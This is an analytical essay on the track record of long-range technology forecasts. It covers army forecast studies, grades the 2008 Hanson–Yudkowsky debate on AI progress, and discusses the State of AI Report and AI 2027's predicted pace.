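In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, US Army researchers Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020, from sources including a think-tank report, a magazine article and an adventure novel. Ten senior Army scientists rated the forecasts' accuracy from 0 to 1, with partial credit for those that were partly right, and the average was 0.76. By contrast, Kott and Perconti report that in Fye and colleagues' study, about 38% of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, but only 14% of those for longer periods.

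Much of this gap probably comes from the scoring rules. Kott and Perconti gave full credit if the technology existed anywhere in the developed world by 2020, as a tested prototype, a product on sale or an experimental system in use, even if it had arrived fifteen years early. Fye and colleagues used the 30% rule, so a forecast could fail because the event happened too soon. They also excluded forecasts of more than 20 years, the range that Kott and Perconti studied. The 0.76 is therefore mainly a score for predicting whether something will happen, while the 14% is a score for predicting its timing.

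The way researchers prepare forecasts for scoring also affects the scores. Kott and Perconti left out vague statements and removed conditions such as "if sufficient progress is made in research". Their list also includes forecasts that nearly contradict each other, such as one author's forecast of an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft and another's that no aircraft or ground vehicle would have one. A pair like that will score about one out of two whatever happens, so its score is little evidence of anyone's foresight.

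As in Albright's study, information technology was easier to forecast. Forecasts about sensing, communication and command averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. An older review by George Wise also found large differences between fields, from 18% accuracy for housing technology to 78% in the best field, according to the textbook chapter *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*. The better record for information technology may not extend to AI. If Albright is right, computing was predictable because its trends continued, and self-improving AI matters to forecasters largely because it might break those trends.

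In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) concluded that it was difficult to learn much from any of these studies, including the one he had commissioned. Many old forecasts are too vague to judge. One from 1964 was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and it is unclear whether a program that plays chess better than any person would count. The same document forecast that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had existed since 1942, and Mullins's team struggled with that forecast.

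Other forecasts are too easy, such as one in Mullins's collection that most of the world's people would still be Asian in 2000. Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, so a cautious guess and a firm prediction get the same score. Muehlhauser finds the comparisons with random guessing unconvincing. No one assigned forecasters to methods at random, so a method may look good because people used it on easier questions.

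These scores cover only events that somebody predicted, which is their worst gap for a technology without precedent. Kott and Perconti did not count technologies that nobody on their list foresaw, though they regard such omissions as just as serious as false predictions. A forecaster could correctly predict twenty improvements to existing machines, miss the one invention that made those machines obsolete, and still score 100%.

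Most of the successful forecasts were in fields that already had a record of progress. Of the four that Albright's panel rated highest, three were about computers or communications. Two of the four rated lowest were about human hibernation, which had no comparable record. Few of the cases in these studies resemble a technology that changes how quickly later technologies arrive.

### Grading the side predictions of 2008

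Hanson and Yudkowsky mainly disagreed about whether one AI project could suddenly leave the rest of the world behind. That question is still unresolved, but several of their other disagreements are now easier to judge.

| Question | Yudkowsky's view | Hanson's view | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people build AI by entering facts by hand? | Almost certainly not | It was a promising approach | Systems that learn from data do far better |
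| What mainly drives progress? | Better algorithms | More computing power and knowledge | Algorithms and computing power have both mattered a great deal |
| Will projects benefit from each other's advances? | Incompatible designs will keep most gains local | Designs will converge and gains will spread | Designs have converged, and methods spread easily |
| Will AI or software copies of brains come first? | Probably AI | Copies were slightly more likely | AI is far ahead |

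The question about hand-built knowledge concerned Cyc, a database in which people had recorded huge numbers of facts in logical form. Douglas Lenat created it after building EURISKO. Hanson accepted Lenat's view that AI learned slowly because it started with too little knowledge. Yudkowsky suggested replacing every English word in the database with a meaningless string and asking what knowledge would remain. He thought some simple mathematics might remain, but nothing about the real world.

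Today's language models surpass Cyc at almost everything without having imported its facts. By 2011 Hanson had acknowledged that Cyc might contain too little knowledge, or the wrong kind. Yudkowsky made the better forecast because he asked how the program worked, a kind of reasoning Hanson warned against relying on.

Yudkowsky did worse on computing power. He guessed that an ordinary desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as clever as a person's. Hanson thought that AI advanced when hardware became cheap enough for researchers to use old methods on a larger scale. This fits well with what happened in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet set off the current wave of AI. Its designers ran it on graphics chips, which let them make it much larger than they otherwise could have. Developers have used far more computing power since then, which would have greatly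 surprised someone who shared Yudkowsky's view in 2008.

Yudkowsky's defenders reply that researchers in 2008 wouldn't have known what to do with today's chips, but could have made quick progress with today's research papers. Algorithms have certainly mattered, as the growth figures in the review of Cotra's forecast imply that their efficiency rose almost as fast as computation. Yudkowsky has also said that AI needs so much computing power because researchers don't understand intelligence well enough to manage with less. That may be true, but it makes his claim about the desktop computer very hard to test, because any failure to build such a mind can be explained by researchers not yet understanding enough.

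Yudkowsky argued that AI projects would gain little from each other's improvements, because the projects of 2008 had very different designs. Hanson replied that new technologies usually start in many styles and later converge, as cars did after early experiments with steam. Most leading AI systems now use the transformer, so an improvement to that design can help with text, images and speech. Hanson made his forecast by treating AI as a member of a class of technologies, and it has held up well so far.

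This result is somewhat disputed. Developers still train most new models largely from scratch. Researchers can combine two models by averaging their internal values, but usually only if the models shared an early stage of training. Yudkowsky was talking partly about AIs exchanging what they had learned, which remains difficult. Hanson's view holds up better for methods, which people can carry from one project to another. The spread of methods may be enough to help rivals catch up with a leading company and keep it from pulling far ahead.

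Yudkowsky and Hanson also drew different lessons from AlphaGo Zero, a program that in 2017 learned to play Go better than any person without studying human games. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that AI could do without the knowledge people had built up over centuries. Hanson considered it very weak evidence, because his view had always allowed specialised programs to improve quickly without that knowledge. Language models are a better test of general ability, and they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. This supports Hanson's belief in the importance of accumulated knowledge, though not the hand-built form he had favoured.

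Yudkowsky later wrote that reality had turned out to be even further from Hanson's position than his own was. He had argued that AI could handle many subjects without a special design for each, and systems then did so with even less architectural complexity than he had expected. However, a clear statement of that prediction is hard to find in the debate. He said there that an AI with humanlike skill at biological research would need a mind able to learn many other jobs, but that claim is about the range of the AI's abilities, which could come from a simple or a complicated design.

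In the same statement, Yudkowsky conceded that he had not expected AI to get so far just by running on more computing power. He now thought it might reach or pass the human level without self-improvement, and could advance quickly before any feedback loop took hold. So even where he claimed to have been right about the result, progress had not come from the cause he had emphasised in 2008.

Hanson might come out slightly ahead in the table, since computing power and sharing were more central to the dispute than Cyc. But the total depends on which predictions the grader picks from about 700 pages and how generously they read them. If people who know the outcome still can't agree on who predicted it, the original predictions were probably too vague.

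The grades are also hard to attribute to just one method or the other. Hanson recommended using abstractions that had already proved useful. His forecast about sharing did this, but his support for Cyc relied on Lenat's untested explanation of why machines learn slowly.

### Forecasts of recent AI progress

More recent forecasters have made their predictions easier to check. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes predictions for the following twelve months and grades them itself. State of AI Report's *Predictions* lists 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses for the 2018 to 2025 editions. Counting each partial hit as half gives 57%, with lows of 44% for the 2018 edition and 45% for the 2025 edition. The graders argue that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because they mostly predict unlikely events, such as a particular company deal collapsing. This is reasonable,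 but nobody can tell how much skill the 57% reflects without an estimate of how unlikely the events were.

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is a harder test. In its detailed scenario, AI takes over more and more of AI research, which accelerates progress. When its authors graded the predictions for 2025, they estimated that actual progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, a figure they later revised to nearer 75%. A step that the scenario expected to take a year would take about 18 months at the lower pace and 16 at the higher one.

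The scenario's pace was therefore too fast, but not wildly so for a scenario that many readers considered extreme. By contrast, the median forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panels were too low for recent benchmarks. The two results aren't directly comparable, because one concerns the pace of a whole scenario and the other scores on particular tests. Still, the panels' error suggests that the middle of expert opinion is not necessarily a safe estimate.

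Both results are mainly about the period before self-improving AI, when people still did much of the research. The disagreements over an intelligence explosion are about what happens later, and early progress can look almost the same whichever side is right.

One year of progress is not enough to estimate *a* reliably in the feedback equation dy/dt = y^a. Suppose that three AI projects start out improving at the same speed but have different values of *a*. If capability first doubles in 12 months with *a* at 1, it takes 12.4 months with *a* at 0.9 and 11.6 months with *a* at 1.1. Twenty doublings would take about 43 years with *a* at 0.9 and less than 11 years with *a* at 1.1. In the first year, both projects are less than two weeks from the middle case, a much smaller difference than the error in *AI 2027*'s pace. A forecaster could therefore score well on 2025 with the wrong value of *a*,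 or badly with the right one.

### Giving credit to a method

A forecast can combine several methods, so its overall score doesn't show which part of the reasoning made it accurate or inaccurate. A scenario like *AI 2027* requires both a causal account of how AI speeds up research and an estimate of the current pace, which can come from a trend. Yudkowsky's objection to Cyc was about causes, but it also relied on an abstraction, because he had to decide that what mattered was whether the program connected words with the world.

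To compare the methods fairly, researchers would need to assign forecasters to methods at random, give them all the same questions, and have them state probabilities in advance. They could do this now with questions about the next year of AI research, such as how much a new model will speed up a company's experiments. The results would show which method works best while progress still resembles the recent past.

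Forecasters can also make their mistakes easier to trace by publishing each assumption separately. Cotra did this, so Crox could trace most of Cotra's error to algorithms rather than to the comparison with the brain.
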